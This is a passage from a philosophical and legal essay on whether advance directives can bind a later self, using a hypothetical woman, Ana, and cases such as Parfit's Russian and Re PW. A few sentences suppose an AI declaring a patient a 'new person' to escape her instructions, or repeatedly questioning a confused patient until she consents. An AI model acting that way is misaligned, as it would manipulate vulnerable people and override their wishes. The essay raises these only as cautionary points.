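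### Replies to the argument from identity

In their book *Deciding for Others*, Buchanan and the philosopher Dan Brock set a very low threshold for remaining the same person. On their view, nearly every conscious patient is still the person who signed the directive. Only catastrophic brain damage would end that person, and it would leave no new person behind. Buchanan had already concluded in *Advance directives and the personal identity problem* (1988) that nobody in such cases has to choose between the old person's wishes and a new person's life. Buchanan and Brock think the law should give a directive almost the force of a competent patient's present choice, because if doctors and relatives could limit its authority, the paternalistic ones would ignore it.

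They also consider what would follow if identity did fail, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If the successor is a person, she has a person's rights, and no one else may run her life. If she is not a person, her predecessor has "something like a property right" over her, comparable to people's right to decide what happens to their corpses. The encyclopedia calls this controversial, since the successor may still be conscious. The comparison fits Ana especially badly, because a corpse does not reach for anything and will not recover, whereas the treatment in case two would turn the supposed non-person back into a person. Anyone who keeps the property right but sets the threshold for identity higher must also accept that a directive could lapse when the patient became a different person and revive when she ceased to be a person.

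In his work on the ethics of killing, Jeff McMahan asks how much reason a person has at one time to care, for her own sake, about herself at another. We ordinarily assume that this prudential concern is complete for oneself and absent for everyone else. McMahan does not claim that dementia creates a new individual, but he thinks prudential concern should weaken as psychological ties do, so that what is in a person's interest depends on when she considers it. On this view, the woman who signs a directive has only slight prudential reason to care about the patient she will become, whose interests are almost as separate from hers as a stranger's.

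McMahan nevertheless sides with the directive. His example is a woman devoted to creative intellectual work who learns that she has early Alzheimer's and regards life with dementia as horribly degrading. He argues that her rational, autonomous self governed most of her life and that her years before the disease formed a closely unified whole, while the later patient has no strong interest in living on. Ott (2009), in *Personal Identity and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives*, argues that this is inconsistent, because if the weak ties between the woman and the later patient make her life as a whole matter less to the patient, they should weaken the directive too.

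McMahan could reply that nothing later can weaken the unity of her earlier years, because that unity is a fact about those years. That would be a reason to respect her wishes in general, but it does not explain why they should govern a patient to whom, on McMahan's own account, she is barely connected. Ott's charge therefore seems fair. Ott's solution draws on the philosopher Lynne Baker, who holds that a body constitutes a person without being identical to one. On this view, the organism in the bed made the directive when it constituted a person. No new being has come into existence since then, so the organism is bound by its own decision rather than a stranger's.

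McMahan's reasons also count against obeying the refusal once recovery is possible. In case two, overriding it would leave Ana rational and autonomous, and she might live another sixty years, longer than the time between writing the refusal and falling ill. The length of her earlier life and its higher abilities would then no longer favour the woman of thirty.

DeGrazia rejects the someone-else problem's assumption that we are essentially persons and so cease to exist when we lose personhood. If we are essentially something simpler, such as a human animal or a conscious mind, we can lose personhood and live on, just as a child lives on after growing up. Identity then gives no reason to set Ana's refusal aside. McMahan's question about concern remains, and DeGrazia answers it by appealing to the story a person tells about her own life. If Ana at thirty saw the old woman with dementia as a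 true stage of that story, Ana had strong reason to care about that woman. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that this makes prudential concern partly a matter of choice. A man who deludes himself into treating a stranger's life as part of his own story does not gain prudential reasons to care about the stranger.

Other writers look at the person's life from the outside. The legal scholar Nancy Rhoden argued against Dresser that considering the patient only as she is now cuts her off from the history, values and relationships that made her a moral agent. The philosopher Marya Schechtman counts social life among the things that make someone the same person over time. A woman with dementia still has a place in her family, and they keep it for her by visiting, celebrating her birthday and making sure she wears her own clothes. Seen this way, Ana's life is obviously one life. But an onlooker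 can't tell from its unity which part should govern the rest, and any history of it would have to include both her refusal at thirty and her request at sixty.

In *Advance Care Planning*, Jecker (2016) argues that earlier wishes can count even if the earlier person is gone. The successor lives in her predecessor's body and home, sees her friends and doctor, and spends her money. Jecker thinks this relationship gives the predecessor a stake in the successor's welfare. On her view, adapted forms of prudence and integrity, not autonomy, should guide the predecessor's decisions about the successor. This gives the predecessor less authority than Dworkin does, because it also makes her responsible for the successor's good.

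People also seem to judge their own case differently from other people's. Toomey (2024), in *Capacity and Medical Decision-Making in First- and Third-Person Perspectives*, asks readers how they would want others to decide for them if they had dementia, and whether they would decide for someone else in the same way. In a study described in The Psychologist, participants were more likely to insist on the patient's pre-dementia wish when the patient in the story was themselves than when it was a friend or a stranger. They also thought the same decline would take them further from their "true self" than it would take another person from theirs.

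These answers fit poorly with the fading argument, because participants gave the old wish more authority in the case where they thought more of the self had gone. They may have seen the directive as the last wish their true self could express. The answers don't show whether identity persists.

### One patient, two states

In all these cases the later self is permanent, but a Dutch patient described by Leentjens and colleagues in *Manipulation of mental competence* (2004) could move between two states in hours. The 62-year-old had advanced Parkinson's disease and had been receiving deep brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes pass a current into the brain, for three years. The stimulation had made him manic, and a mood stabiliser did not help. He behaved chaotically, believed he was a great man, ran up serious debts and lost the competence to make decisions. No stimulator setting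 controlled both the mania and the Parkinson's symptoms. When his doctors adjusted it so that his insight returned, his Parkinson's symptoms became so severe that he could not leave his bed.

He could live in a nursing home without stimulation, mentally clear but physically disabled, or on a psychiatric ward with stimulation, manic but with a body that worked tolerably well. His doctors asked him to choose while the stimulation was off and he was competent. He chose stimulation, and the authorities legally committed him to a psychiatric hospital, in accordance with his wishes.

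Leentjens later discussed the case with Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) as an example of how brain stimulation may affect identity. The man does not seem to have thought he was choosing for somebody else. He accepted confinement and mania to move again, which makes sense only if he expected to be the one moving. Had the manic man been a different person, the patient would have been giving up his own existence and locking up a stranger. The philosopher Kraemer suggests that the patient may have felt more authentic with the stimulator on, but *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* points out that this is Kraemer's speculation, not the patient's testimony.

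Since the effects of the current wear off, the patient could decide with a clear mind after experiencing both states. *No going back?* connects this with L. A. Paul's problem of choosing an experience that will change the chooser, which also arises for Ana. In *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, Meier and D'Sa (2025) distinguish a stimulator's effects on whether a patient can decide from its effects on what a competent patient chooses. Their invented patient, Ruth, has Parkinson's and bowel cancer and is competent whether her stimulator is on or off. With it on, her mood is low and she turns down a demanding operation that might remove the cancer. With it off, she feels able to face the operation. Meier and D'Sa propose using this reversibility to ask patients like Ruth for their decision in both states. If the answers are the same, the device did not produce the preference.

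The method would suit an enhancement that Ana could switch off. If she still wanted it after a week without it, the enhancement would be much less likely to have produced her approval. But someone must enhance her before anyone can compare her answers, and her standing refusal forbids that until she revokes it. Turning a stimulator off also leaves scarred tissue and perhaps lasting changes in the brain, so the "off" state is not quite the original one. And if the two answers differ, as Ruth's do, asking twice shows the conflict but does not resolve it.

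### Debts, marriages and pensions

Suppose that at thirty Ana also married, took out a long mortgage and began paying into a pension. If losing half her connections made her a new person, then at fifty-two she would owe the bank nothing, her husband would be a widower and a stranger would be due to receive her pension. Buchanan and Brock use consequences like these to defend their low threshold. Contracts, promises, criminal liability and moral praise and blame all depend on people remaining the same person for a long time, and Buchanan and Brock see no good reason to take on the burden of rebuilding those practices.

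A theory of identity can be inconvenient and still be true. But if Parfit is right that any line dividing an earlier person from a later one is arbitrary, then drawing one is a practical choice, and it is fair to consider the social problems it would cause. The objection is therefore strong against anyone who would cancel Ana's refusal by declaring her a different person.

It is weaker against the argument from degree. Gligorov and Vitrano can say that Ana is the same woman, still married and still in debt, and deny only that her old values should control her treatment. Her other obligations also differ in kind from the refusal. The bank lent its money in reliance on her promise, so its claim doesn't depend on her still wanting the house. Divorce can end a marriage even though both spouses are still the same people, and a pension gives the later Ana something she is likely to want. Her refusal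 restricts only her, and she made it because of convictions she may have dropped. We can consistently hold her to the mortgage and let her out of the refusal. But this argument hardly needs a theory of identity, and it comes close to Carter's view that a directive depends on the reasons behind it.

A loose test of whether someone is still the same person would also be easy to abuse, because an AI could get around any instruction Ana had left by declaring her a new person. Müller and colleagues argued that the debate over identity poses a similar threat to neurosurgical patients, since some theories would justify ignoring their directives. *Is the Personal Identity Debate a "Threat" to Neurosurgical Patients?* replies that this charge is too broad. Much of what people say about becoming or discovering themselves expresses ideals about how to live, and probably could not justify overriding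 anybody's directive.

Gligorov and Vitrano suggest that a directive should have about as much authority as a parent's decision for a child. Jehovah's Witnesses, for example, may refuse blood for themselves but not for their children. By that standard, Ana at thirty could decline enhancement for her later self, much as a parent may for a child, but she would have less freedom to refuse a cure for dementia. If one treatment would both cure and enhance her, the case for overriding her refusal rests on the cure.

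## Can a person bind a later self who is competent and disagrees?

At thirty, Ana added "even if I later ask" to her refusal, trying to take the decision away from herself at sixty. Dworkin's arguments do not support holding her to that refusal while she is competent, and the arguments about identity can only weaken it. But people sometimes ask others to ignore what they will say later, and others are sometimes right to comply.

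The economist Thomas Schelling began his lecture *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982) with a scene from a film of *Moby Dick*. The whale has taken Captain Ahab's leg, and the ship's blacksmith is about to seal the wound with a red-hot iron. Ahab understands what is coming and what will happen to him without it, and he begs the men to stop. Three sailors hold him down anyway. Schelling points out that nobody doubts they did what they had to do, and that Ahab later bears them no grudge.

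Schelling considers cases where a person wants now to block a choice he expects to want later. In ordinary planning, the later wishes are the ones that matter, so someone who books a ski holiday eight months ahead tries to guess what he will enjoy then. If he expects to want to watch a late film, he makes sure his hotel room has a television. A person with a problem of self-command would pay extra to have the television disconnected because he expects to want the film.

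The philosopher Jon Elster gave an influential account of such tactics in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). According to Verbeek's *Rational Self-Commitment* (2007), Elster's view is that a person binds herself if she acts now so that she will have fewer options later, and if doing this is easier than resisting when the time comes. Ana's written refusal doesn't meet this definition by itself, because it removes no options. It would if whoever controlled the enhancement agreed to enforce it. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster came to doubt his earlier view of constitutions as a form of self-binding, because the people who write them mostly bind others. One could similarly doubt whether a woman of thirty who makes rules for her sixty-year-old self is binding herself or someone else.

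### Which self to help

Schelling first thought Ahab was an easy case, because in Ahab's place he would have thanked the sailors afterwards. Then he began to wonder what the thanks would prove, since the Ahab who gives them no longer has to face the hot iron. If his other leg became infected and needed the same treatment, he might want to take his thanks back. A bystander who won't be burned is also badly placed to judge whether the pain is worth it.

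Economists struggle to weigh one person's pleasure against another person's pain because they have no agreed way to measure both on one scale. Schelling thinks he is no better able to compare his own pleasure and pain at two different times. He still sides with the Ahab who wants to live, but admits that he is taking sides and has not shown that this Ahab is right.

Outsiders have interests too. Schelling had given up smoking and preferred the people near him not to smoke. He also noticed that he wrote about getting out of bed only when he was awake, so the self who wanted to stay in bed had no say. In Ana's case, a company that sells enhancements would profit from siding with her sixty-year-old self, while relatives who shared her old convictions might be too quick to side with her thirty-year-old self.

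It may not help to ask which self is the real one. Schelling imagines a patient who begs to die every night and at midday is relieved that nobody listened. Both wishes may be authentic, and then the problem is how to treat them fairly. In a footnote, Schelling reports a test that Elster had proposed. Usually one self plans ahead and tries to limit what the other can do, while the other cares only about the present episode. Elster takes this difference as a reason to treat the planner as authentic. The test gives a plausible answer for a smoker who throws away his cigarettes each morning and hunts for them each evening. It can't be used to choose between Ana at thirty and Ana at sixty, because both are planning for the rest of her life.

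### Three reasons for binding

Whether others should hold Ana to her refusal may depend on why she expected to change her mind. Verbeek explores the possible reasons by moving Ulysses to a modern city. After a day at the office in Troy, Ulysses must pass his favourite bar, the Sirens, on the way home to Penelope and dinner in Ithaca. Verbeek gives three versions of what happens when his friends call him in:

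- Ulysses still prefers to go home, so he had no need to decide in advance.
- He still judges that going home is better, but his will is weak and he goes in.
- His reason is intact but his preferences have shifted, and he now judges that a few beers would be better than dinner.

Elster recommends the same remedy for a shifted preference as for a weak will, such as taking a route that avoids the bar. Verbeek thinks a decision can be enough when only the preference will shift. Outside the bar, Ulysses will have to choose quickly and may misjudge what each evening is worth, so he has reason to stick to what he decided at leisure. The philosopher Govert den Hartogh, whom Verbeek discusses, compares this to following a doctor's orders. The earlier decision has authority because the person was better placed to judge when he made it. It loses that authority if new information or a calmer moment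 later puts him in a better position.

Verbeek contrasts Ulysses with Mark, an eleven-year-old who finds girls disgusting. Mark has noticed that slightly older boys stop thinking so, and he expects that he will too. Verbeek sees no reason for Mark to vow to avoid girls for ever, because what is good for him will have changed by sixteen, and he has no grounds for thinking that his judgment will be worse then.

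These cases suggest three reasons for wanting to bind oneself. A person may expect to lose her reason, as Homer's Ulysses did and as psychiatric patients do when they sign self-binding directives. She may expect a temptation that will pass, like the drinker outside the bar or a gambler who has himself banned from a casino. Or, like Mark, she may expect her values to change for good.

The usual justification for binding oneself against madness or passing temptation is that the person later returns to their original view. Schelling observes that when a friend asks for help staying sober, any obligation we feel is usually to the sober man, to whom we will have to explain ourselves tomorrow. After a lasting change of values, the person may never return to the original view. If an AI turns Ana away at sixty, she will probably still want to be enhanced when it has to explain itself to her at sixty-one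 and at seventy.

A later return to the original view is not a perfect test, however. Suppose a man fears that a cult will recruit him and asks his friends to keep him out of it. If they fail, he may stay in the cult contentedly for life and never be glad that they tried. His request was still sensible, because he had reason to expect the cult to bypass his judgment rather than persuade him. Such a change is more like losing one's reason than growing up, even though it is permanent.

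Ana may have had a similar fear, that fashion or pressure at work would wear her down. If they did, there is reason to doubt her request at sixty, but the natural response would be to get her away from the pressure, give her time and ask again. If she still wants the enhancement, her old fear is no longer a reason to refuse her. Her earlier refusal then rests only on a value that she held at thirty and has since given up, and in that respect she is like Mark.

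### The Russian and his wife

The best-known example of binding against a lasting change of values comes from Parfit, who first described it in 1973. A young Russian in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and plans to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. He says his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think he has ceased to exist. In middle age he loses them and asks her to revoke the document.

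Parfit notes that most of us think a person of sound mind can always release someone from a promise made to him, whatever the promise says. He later compared this to a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to ignore any later order not to. If the general then orders a retreat, the troops should retreat. Ana's "even if I later ask" is much like the general's instruction to ignore later orders. Parfit says a smoker who begs for a cigarette is different because addiction impairs his judgment.

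The wife may accept all this and still believe she is bound. She may think that when her husband lost his ideals, one self replaced another, and that the only man who could release her from the promise is gone. Parfit thinks she could sincerely see it this way, and feel that giving in would betray the young man she married.

Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, argues that this reasoning is self-defeating. On Parfit's view, one self's promise cannot commit another. If the middle-aged husband is a new self who cannot release his wife from her promise, then the young man had no right to give away that new self's inheritance. Beck adds that the wife has also changed over some twenty years, so she may no longer be the self who promised. If she is still that self, her husband presumably keeps some power to release her, because he still has many of the young man's memories, traits and projects,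 and she made her promise to the whole man, not just to his socialist side.

Ana's case raises the same difficulty. The refusal she made at thirty can bind her at sixty only if she has not changed too much since then, and in that case she can also change her mind and cancel it.

Suppose the politics were reversed, and the young man despised the peasants and made his wife promise never to let him give them any land. At fifty he becomes a socialist and wants to give it all away. Few readers would want her to stop him. Anyone who would hold the first husband to his youthful wishes but not the second is probably thinking of the peasants' interests. The wife in Parfit's story may well be right to withhold her consent, since the peasants need the land and her husband chose to give her a veto. But the peasants' need would be a reason to restrain a selfish landowner whatever he had believed when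 he was young. Ana's refusal protects nobody comparable, so the case for enforcing it has to rest almost entirely on her authority over herself.

### Promises to oneself

Perhaps Ana at thirty made a promise to herself. Many philosophers doubt that this is possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* traces the doubt to Hobbes, who argued that a sovereign who can repeal the laws is not subject to them: "he is free, that can be free when he will". In 1959 Marcus Singer turned it into an argument with three premises:

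1. If A has a duty to B, then B has a right against A.
2. If B has a right against A, then B can give it up and release A from the duty.
3. Nobody can release themselves from a duty.

If Ana owed a duty to herself, she would have a right against herself by the first premise and could release herself from the duty by the second. But the third premise is that nobody can release herself from a duty. It follows that there are no duties to oneself, so a promise to oneself creates no obligation.

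Muñoz, in *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself*, rejects the third premise. Following G. A. Cohen, he argues that a ruler who has the power to repeal a law is still bound by it until he does so. Being able to get free is different from being free already. In the notation of deontic logic, which studies obligation and permission, Hobbes's principle is

◊◊p → ◊p

where the diamond means "it is permissible that". The formula says that anything we may make permissible is permissible already. Muñoz's counterexample is a neighbour's bicycle. You may ask to borrow it, and if your neighbour agrees you may ride it, but you may not ride it before then. In the same way, Ana can be bound by a promise to herself and still have the power to end it.

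But Muñoz himself says that a promise of this kind has very little force. Suppose you have promised to collect a friend from the airport and you know he would happily let you off. You have a reason not to abandon him without a word. According to Muñoz, though, the promise does not give you a reason to make the drive, because you could just as well phone and ask him to release you. Muñoz thinks a real reason for doing something must hold whatever you decide to do, and this one disappears once you make the call. By the same reasoning, Ana's promise counts against accepting enhancement while the promise stands, but not against ending the promise and then accepting.

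A whim may not be enough for release, though. Kanygina, in *Duties to Oneself and Their Alleged Incoherence* (2021), argues that people free themselves from duties to themselves only if they do so autonomously. In one example, Linda, a diabetic who craves cake, tells herself that a piece or two can do no harm, and later feels guilty. Kanygina thinks the guilt is appropriate, because such a careless decision does not cancel Linda's duty to look after her health. This requirement would stop Ana from dropping a solemn promise in a moment of enthusiasm, but not after she had thought carefully about the enhancement and understood its risks.

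In *Promising Ourselves, Promising Others* (2015), Dannenberg borrows Nietzsche's idea of a "memory of the will" and describes self-promising as an activity of the will that preserves and protects a person's values. It need not come from self-distrust. On this account, Ana's promise would give her a reason to pay attention if her conviction began to slip over the years, and perhaps to remind herself why she had held it. But she has to keep the value alive herself. An AI that enforced her refusal after she had stopped caring about it would control what she did without preserving the value.

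The later self may also have a claim against the earlier one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Paul Schofield holds that we owe it to ourselves not to harm ourselves in the future or severely restrict our future choices. The encyclopedia gives Parfit's Russian as one example of such a restriction. Schofield argues that we cannot waive this duty in advance because we do not yet have the perspective from which we will object. If he is right, Ana at thirty may have wronged herself at sixty by trying to make her refusal permanent.

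Muñoz replies that Schofield's view is too strict. It would forbid a patient from agreeing to have his wisdom teeth removed if he will be groggy and sore for a while afterwards, even though the operation spares him worse trouble later. The objection works because the same patient gains from the operation. It is less help to Ana, because at sixty she does not think she gains from being bound.

The encyclopedia also describes Matej Cíbik's case of Amy, an eighteen-year-old so in love with a pop star that she has his name and image tattooed on her face, neck and hands. Cíbik thinks she is reckless towards her future self. A permanent refusal of enhancement would be a little like Amy's tattoos, and so would a permanent enhancement, since either could outlast the outlook that led to it. In defence of people like Amy, the encyclopedia notes that anyone who moves abroad for love also gives up later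 options for the sake of the present, and that a life without such choices would hardly be worth living.

Munch, in *What We Owe Past Selves*, assumes that we should respect the privacy of the dead and argues that we should sometimes respect the privacy of our past selves too. If so, Ana at sixty might owe it to her younger self not to publish the diary in which she explained her refusal. But that duty would only require her to keep some old secrets, which is much less than having to live by the diary's opinions.

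Someone determined to be bound may have a way around the paradox. Muñoz mentions Daniel Kading's suggestion that a person who receives a promise could transfer the right to release the promisor to a third party. The Russian did something similar when he made revocation depend on his wife. Ana at thirty could have an enhancement provider promise never to treat her, and name her sister as the only person who could cancel the promise. Ana could not then cancel it by herself at sixty, but it would still have to be decided whether anyone should enforce it.

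### Giving up the power to change one's mind

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argues that no one should be able to sell himself into slavery, the extreme case of binding a later self. We normally leave people's voluntary choices alone out of respect for their liberty. A man who sells himself uses his liberty once to give up all future use of it, which defeats the reason for leaving his choice alone. Mill concludes that the principle of freedom cannot require that a person be free not to be free.

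Ana gives up much less than Mill's slave. She would still choose her work, friends and home, and would lose only one option, though possibly an important one. Mill's argument cannot rule out every binding choice that costs a person some freedom, or it would forbid taking a job with a notice period. Schelling argues the opposite, that full freedom includes the freedom to bind oneself, because people will find it hard to borrow money or work with others if nobody can rely on their promises. But this defence applies only when someone else relies on the promise. If Ana's employer or husband had made large sacrifices because of her refusal, they might have a complaint when she dropped it, but otherwise only Ana is relying on it, and she no longer wants it.

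Another of Mill's arguments fits Ana's case better. In *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), he says that people are usually the best judges of their own interests, but makes an exception for irrevocable decisions about what will be best for them in the distant future. He reasons that we trust people's judgment because it rests on experience, whereas this kind of decision comes before the experience and people cannot revise it afterwards. This counts against both a permanent refusal made at thirty and an irreversible enhancement at sixty, so it supports Ana's right to reconsider more clearly than it supports giving her what she asks for.

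Schelling sees several dangers in having the law enforce vows that people make to themselves. The wrong self might act first and use a vow to protect its bad habits. Circumstances may also change. A man who has arranged to pay a penalty whenever he smokes may learn that he is terminally ill and might as well enjoy smoking, or someone may invent harmless tobacco. Similarly, by the time Ana is sixty, she may be offered an enhancement that nobody had imagined when she refused.

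Schelling worries most about coercion. He cites a Los Angeles judge who offered probation instead of prison to a woman convicted of welfare fraud if she agreed to be sterilised. Once people can make legally enforceable vows, employers, parole boards and spouses can demand them. A religious community that opposed enhancement could likewise require its members to sign permanent refusals at eighteen.

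Schelling also points out that a lender has a reason to enforce a loan contract, but hardly anyone has a reason to check whether a man does the twenty push-ups he vowed to do before breakfast. An AI that controlled access to enhancement could enforce Ana's vow for decades with almost no effort. This would make self-binding far more practical, but people would lose the protection they now have against their own rash vows because nobody else bothers to enforce them.

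Schelling neither supports nor opposes legal recognition of such vows, and suggests careful experiments over years or generations. He thinks the risks are smallest when the government does not enforce the vows. Laws that impose a delay are already a mild form of binding. They keep people from acting on a passing impulse but still let them act on a settled wish once the delay is over. Ana at thirty could reasonably ask others to make her wait and think before any enhancement. If she is still competent at the end of the wait and has not changed her mind again, none of the arguments so far gives anyone else good grounds to keep refusing her.

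### Weighing the selves

These arguments are all about which self should win, but a compromise may be possible. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew took a long time to decide whether to adopt a child, and later wrote *Choosing for Changing Selves* about such decisions. A person's present values might favour staying childless, while the values they would have as a parent might favour adopting. Pettigrew proposes that they should think of themselves as a collective made up of their selves at different times. A project description from the University of Bristol compares this to combining many climate scientists' judgments into one estimate of future sea level. Each self has a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how much that self values it. Pettigrew thinks the person should choose the option with the highest weighted average of the selves' utilities.

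Suppose, to invent some numbers, that Ana is sixty and rates two options from 0 to 10 as she would have at thirty, as she does now, and as she expects to at seventy-five:

| Option | Ana at thirty | Ana at sixty | Ana at seventy-five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept enhancement | 0 | 8 | 9 |
| Decline it | 10 | 3 | 2 |

If each self has a weight of one third, accepting scores about 5.7 and declining scores 5, so she should accept. If her thirty-year-old self has half the weight and the other two have a quarter each, accepting scores 4.25 and declining scores 6.25, so she should decline. When the two older selves share the remaining weight equally, she should decline if her thirty-year-old self has more than 37.5% of the total.

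It is hard to say how the weights should be set. Schelling objected in 1982 that there is no agreed way to weight a person's alternating preferences, and that the selves cannot meet to negotiate one. Pettigrew says that most of the book surveys and assesses possible answers. One option is to base the weights on Parfit's connectedness. At the invented rate of loss used earlier, 3% a year, Ana at thirty would get about 20% of the total weight, and Ana should accept. But someone who believes that a person should be loyal to her founding convictions would reject connectedness as the measure, and the calculation gives them no reason to change their mind.

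The scores also raise problems. Ana may have felt strongly about everything at thirty and be calmer at sixty, in which case a 10 from her younger self might mean no more than a 7 from her older self. The score at seventy-five may also depend on what she chooses. She may rate her enhanced life at 9 if she accepts, but rate her unenhanced life at 8, instead of 2, if she declines. With those ratings and equal weights, accepting still scores about 5.7 but declining now scores 7, so she should decline. If every year of life counted as a separate self, an enhancement that gave Ana forty extra years would also add forty selves who would probably favour it.

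Uncertainty about the weights doesn't always matter, because one option may come out ahead under every weighting that seems reasonable. In the first example, Ana can accept without knowing the exact weights if she is sure her thirty-year-old self should get less than a third of the total. The method also gives her a reason to take her old refusal seriously, which she might not do if she thought only her present wishes counted.

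However, Pettigrew's theory is about how a person should make her own decisions. Even if the correct weights favoured declining, this would only show that Ana was about to choose badly, which competent people are normally free to do. Anyone who wanted to overrule her would also have to argue that they were entitled to apply the weights on her behalf.

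## What does the law do when later conduct contradicts an earlier decision?

Judges usually have a signed document, some later behaviour that seems to contradict it, and a patient who needs a decision within days or hours. They do not average the patient's earlier and later preferences. Ana's case at sixty would be fairly easy, because she can still cancel her refusal. The difficult cases involve people who never formally cancelled their earlier decision and no longer can.

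### Two ways for a refusal to fail

Section 25 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* contains two tests that bear on a change of wishes. An advance refusal is not valid if the person has done anything "clearly inconsistent" with the refusal remaining their "fixed decision". It is not applicable if there are reasonable grounds to believe that circumstances exist which the person did not anticipate and would have affected their decision. If a refusal fails either test, others must decide in the patient's best interests, and the document becomes evidence of the patient's past wishes.

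The Act deals with health care, so it would cover an enhancement only if the enhancement counted as treatment. Its tests are still worth applying to Ana's refusal, because the second seems suited to technologies that become available after a refusal is signed. Halliday (2011), in *Legislating to give effect to precedent autonomy*, gives new or improved therapies as an example of an unanticipated circumstance. According to the official code of practice, a refusal made long ago is also more open to doubt.

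Suppose Ana writes her refusal at thirty and someone invents the enhancement when she is seventy. She did not anticipate it, but the test also requires that anticipating it would have affected her decision. If she refused because she dreaded brain surgery and the new enhancement is a pill, it probably would have. If she thought people should leave their minds as nature made them, a better method would not have affected her decision, and her word "never" suggests that she meant to cover inventions she could not foresee. Had Ana known that one treatment would both cure dementia and enhance her, she might have kept her refusal and added an exception. That would arguably be enough, since the Act requires only that the circumstances would have affected her decision, not that they would have reversed it.

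A refusal must also specify the treatment. It can do so in ordinary language, but "enhance my mind" hardly identifies a procedure that does not exist yet. Halliday expects this requirement to be the hardest to meet, especially for people without a diagnosis from which to predict their future treatment.

English law leaves much of this judgment to the doctor, who is liable for giving a refused treatment only if "satisfied" that the refusal is valid and applicable. Halliday writes that in Germany the patient's legal representative must check whether the directive fits the patient's present situation and still expresses her will, and whether she would decide differently now. The representative discusses this with the doctor, and they go to court only if they disagree.

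In both countries, the law favours keeping the patient alive when there is doubt. That makes sense when the alternative is death, but applying the same rule to enhancement would make any doubt about Ana's refusal a reason to enhance her. If the enhancement is irreversible and she is in no danger, doubt is a better reason to wait than to proceed.

### A refusal that outlived its reason

The English test of inconsistent conduct follows a case decided before the Act, *HE v Hospital NHS Trust and Another* (Munby, 2003). The patient, AE, came from a Muslim family but grew up as a Jehovah's Witness. She signed a form absolutely refusing blood, which was to stay in force until she revoked it in writing. Later she became engaged to a Muslim and promised to return to Islam. When she fell gravely ill and could no longer decide for herself, her father asked the court to let doctors give her blood.

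AE had never revoked the form, but Munby held that it no longer bound anyone because it rested entirely on a faith she had abandoned. He also refused to enforce the requirement that she revoke it in writing, because a person who can decide must be free to change her mind in any way she likes.

The court presumed that AE had been competent when she signed, so anyone who denied this had to prove it. Those who relied on the refusal had to show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it was still valid and applied to the treatment. But they did not have to rule out every imaginable change of heart. Anyone who thought the refusal had lapsed had to point first to something definite, such as words, actions or a loss of faith.

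Ruck Keene explains that judges have since dropped the stricter standard of proof and now ask what is more likely than not, even when a life is at stake, though they still examine the evidence with great care. The Act does not say who must prove that a refusal has lapsed. Ruck Keene suggests that the burden of proof should start with whoever doubts the refusal and may shift once that person makes an arguable case.

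AE's case is easier than most because her refusal had one reason and she gave that reason up while competent. The official *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* (2005) also use a former Jehovah's Witness as their example of inconsistent conduct. If Ana refused enhancement because her church forbade it and then left the church at fifty, the same reasoning would defeat her refusal at eighty-five, even if she had forgotten writing it. If she had only grown less sure over the years, there might be no definite evidence that she had abandoned it. The courts look for evidence that a particular decision has lapsed, which differs from Parfit's idea that commitments weaken as psychological connections fade.

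Ana also tried to exclude any such evidence by adding "even if I later ask". Ruck Keene thinks an advance refusal under English law cannot contain a binding instruction to ignore contrary behaviour, because the statutory test takes that behaviour into account. In a 2012 case about a woman with severe anorexia, the judge said he would have found such an instruction invalid. A court could strike out those words and keep the rest, so Ana would probably be left with "never enhance my mind".

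### A yes and a no, half an hour apart

AE converted while she was competent. The Act does not specify whether behaviour after a person has lost capacity also counts, a question Poole (2021) considered in *Re PW (Jehovah's Witness)*. Mrs W was eighty, had Alzheimer's disease and was severely anaemic from a bleeding stomach tumour. Another bleed would almost certainly kill her without a transfusion, but she might live for five to ten years with blood and further treatment. A junior doctor then discovered that she had signed a document in 2001 refusing blood "under any and all circumstances".

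A consultant geriatrician asked Mrs W whether she would accept a transfusion. She said she would have to think about it. When he explained that it might save her life, she said she would have it "if it was clean blood", by which she meant free from disease. When he asked again half an hour later, she refused. Told that she would die, she replied, "In that case, I'll die," and said that she had made her peace with Jehovah.

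The doctor first thought that the refusal was the competent answer, because the patient understood the consequence and stuck to her refusal. After reflection, he told the court that she had lacked capacity in both conversations. He now thought that her first set of answers had shown some thought, but that the second set was formulaic, like the stock phrases some people with dementia use to cover their confusion.

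Poole heard the case by telephone between 11.45 at night and 3.25 in the morning. Mrs W's daughters told him that she had joined the faith to be a good wife and wanted to live. In 2020 she had made her four children her attorneys for health decisions without mentioning the refusal, although she did not authorise them to decide about life-sustaining treatment. Earlier in 2021 she had insisted that a hospital remove a do-not-resuscitate notice from her records. But she had kept attending Jehovah's Witness meetings until very recently. Poole decided that she lacked capacity, that the refusal was no longer valid and that she should have the blood.

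He held that what a person does or says can defeat a refusal, whether before or after they lose capacity. A court must not strain to find an inconsistency, but wavering may be enough, because a decision that someone repeatedly abandons and returns to may no longer be fixed. On this reading, a person who no longer has the capacity to withdraw a refusal may still undo it without meaning to. Ruck Keene notes that in an earlier case another judge remarked that a patient's recent and fleeting willingness to accept treatment would not have invalidated her refusal. It is hard to tell from the two cases how much wavering would defeat a refusal.

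Ana's reaching for the treatment at eighty-five would therefore carry some weight in England, though a gesture is weaker evidence than anything Mrs W said. The case also shows how much may depend on the way a person is questioned. Mrs W said yes after hearing that blood could save her life, but half an hour later she said no when the doctor prompted her about transfusions. If any wavering could defeat a refusal, an AI trying to provide an enhancement could keep asking a confused person until she said yes.

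### The Dutch euthanasia case

In case three, Ana asked for something in advance and now resists it. The closest legal precedent comes from the Netherlands, where a written directive can replace an oral request for euthanasia once a patient can no longer express her will. The doctor must still be satisfied that she is suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement. *First prosecution of a Dutch doctor since the Euthanasia Act of 2002* (Asscher and van de Vathorst, 2019) describes a woman who signed such a directive after she was diagnosed with Alzheimer's disease in 2012. Her mother had spent twelve years in a nursing home with dementia, and the woman did not want the same fate.

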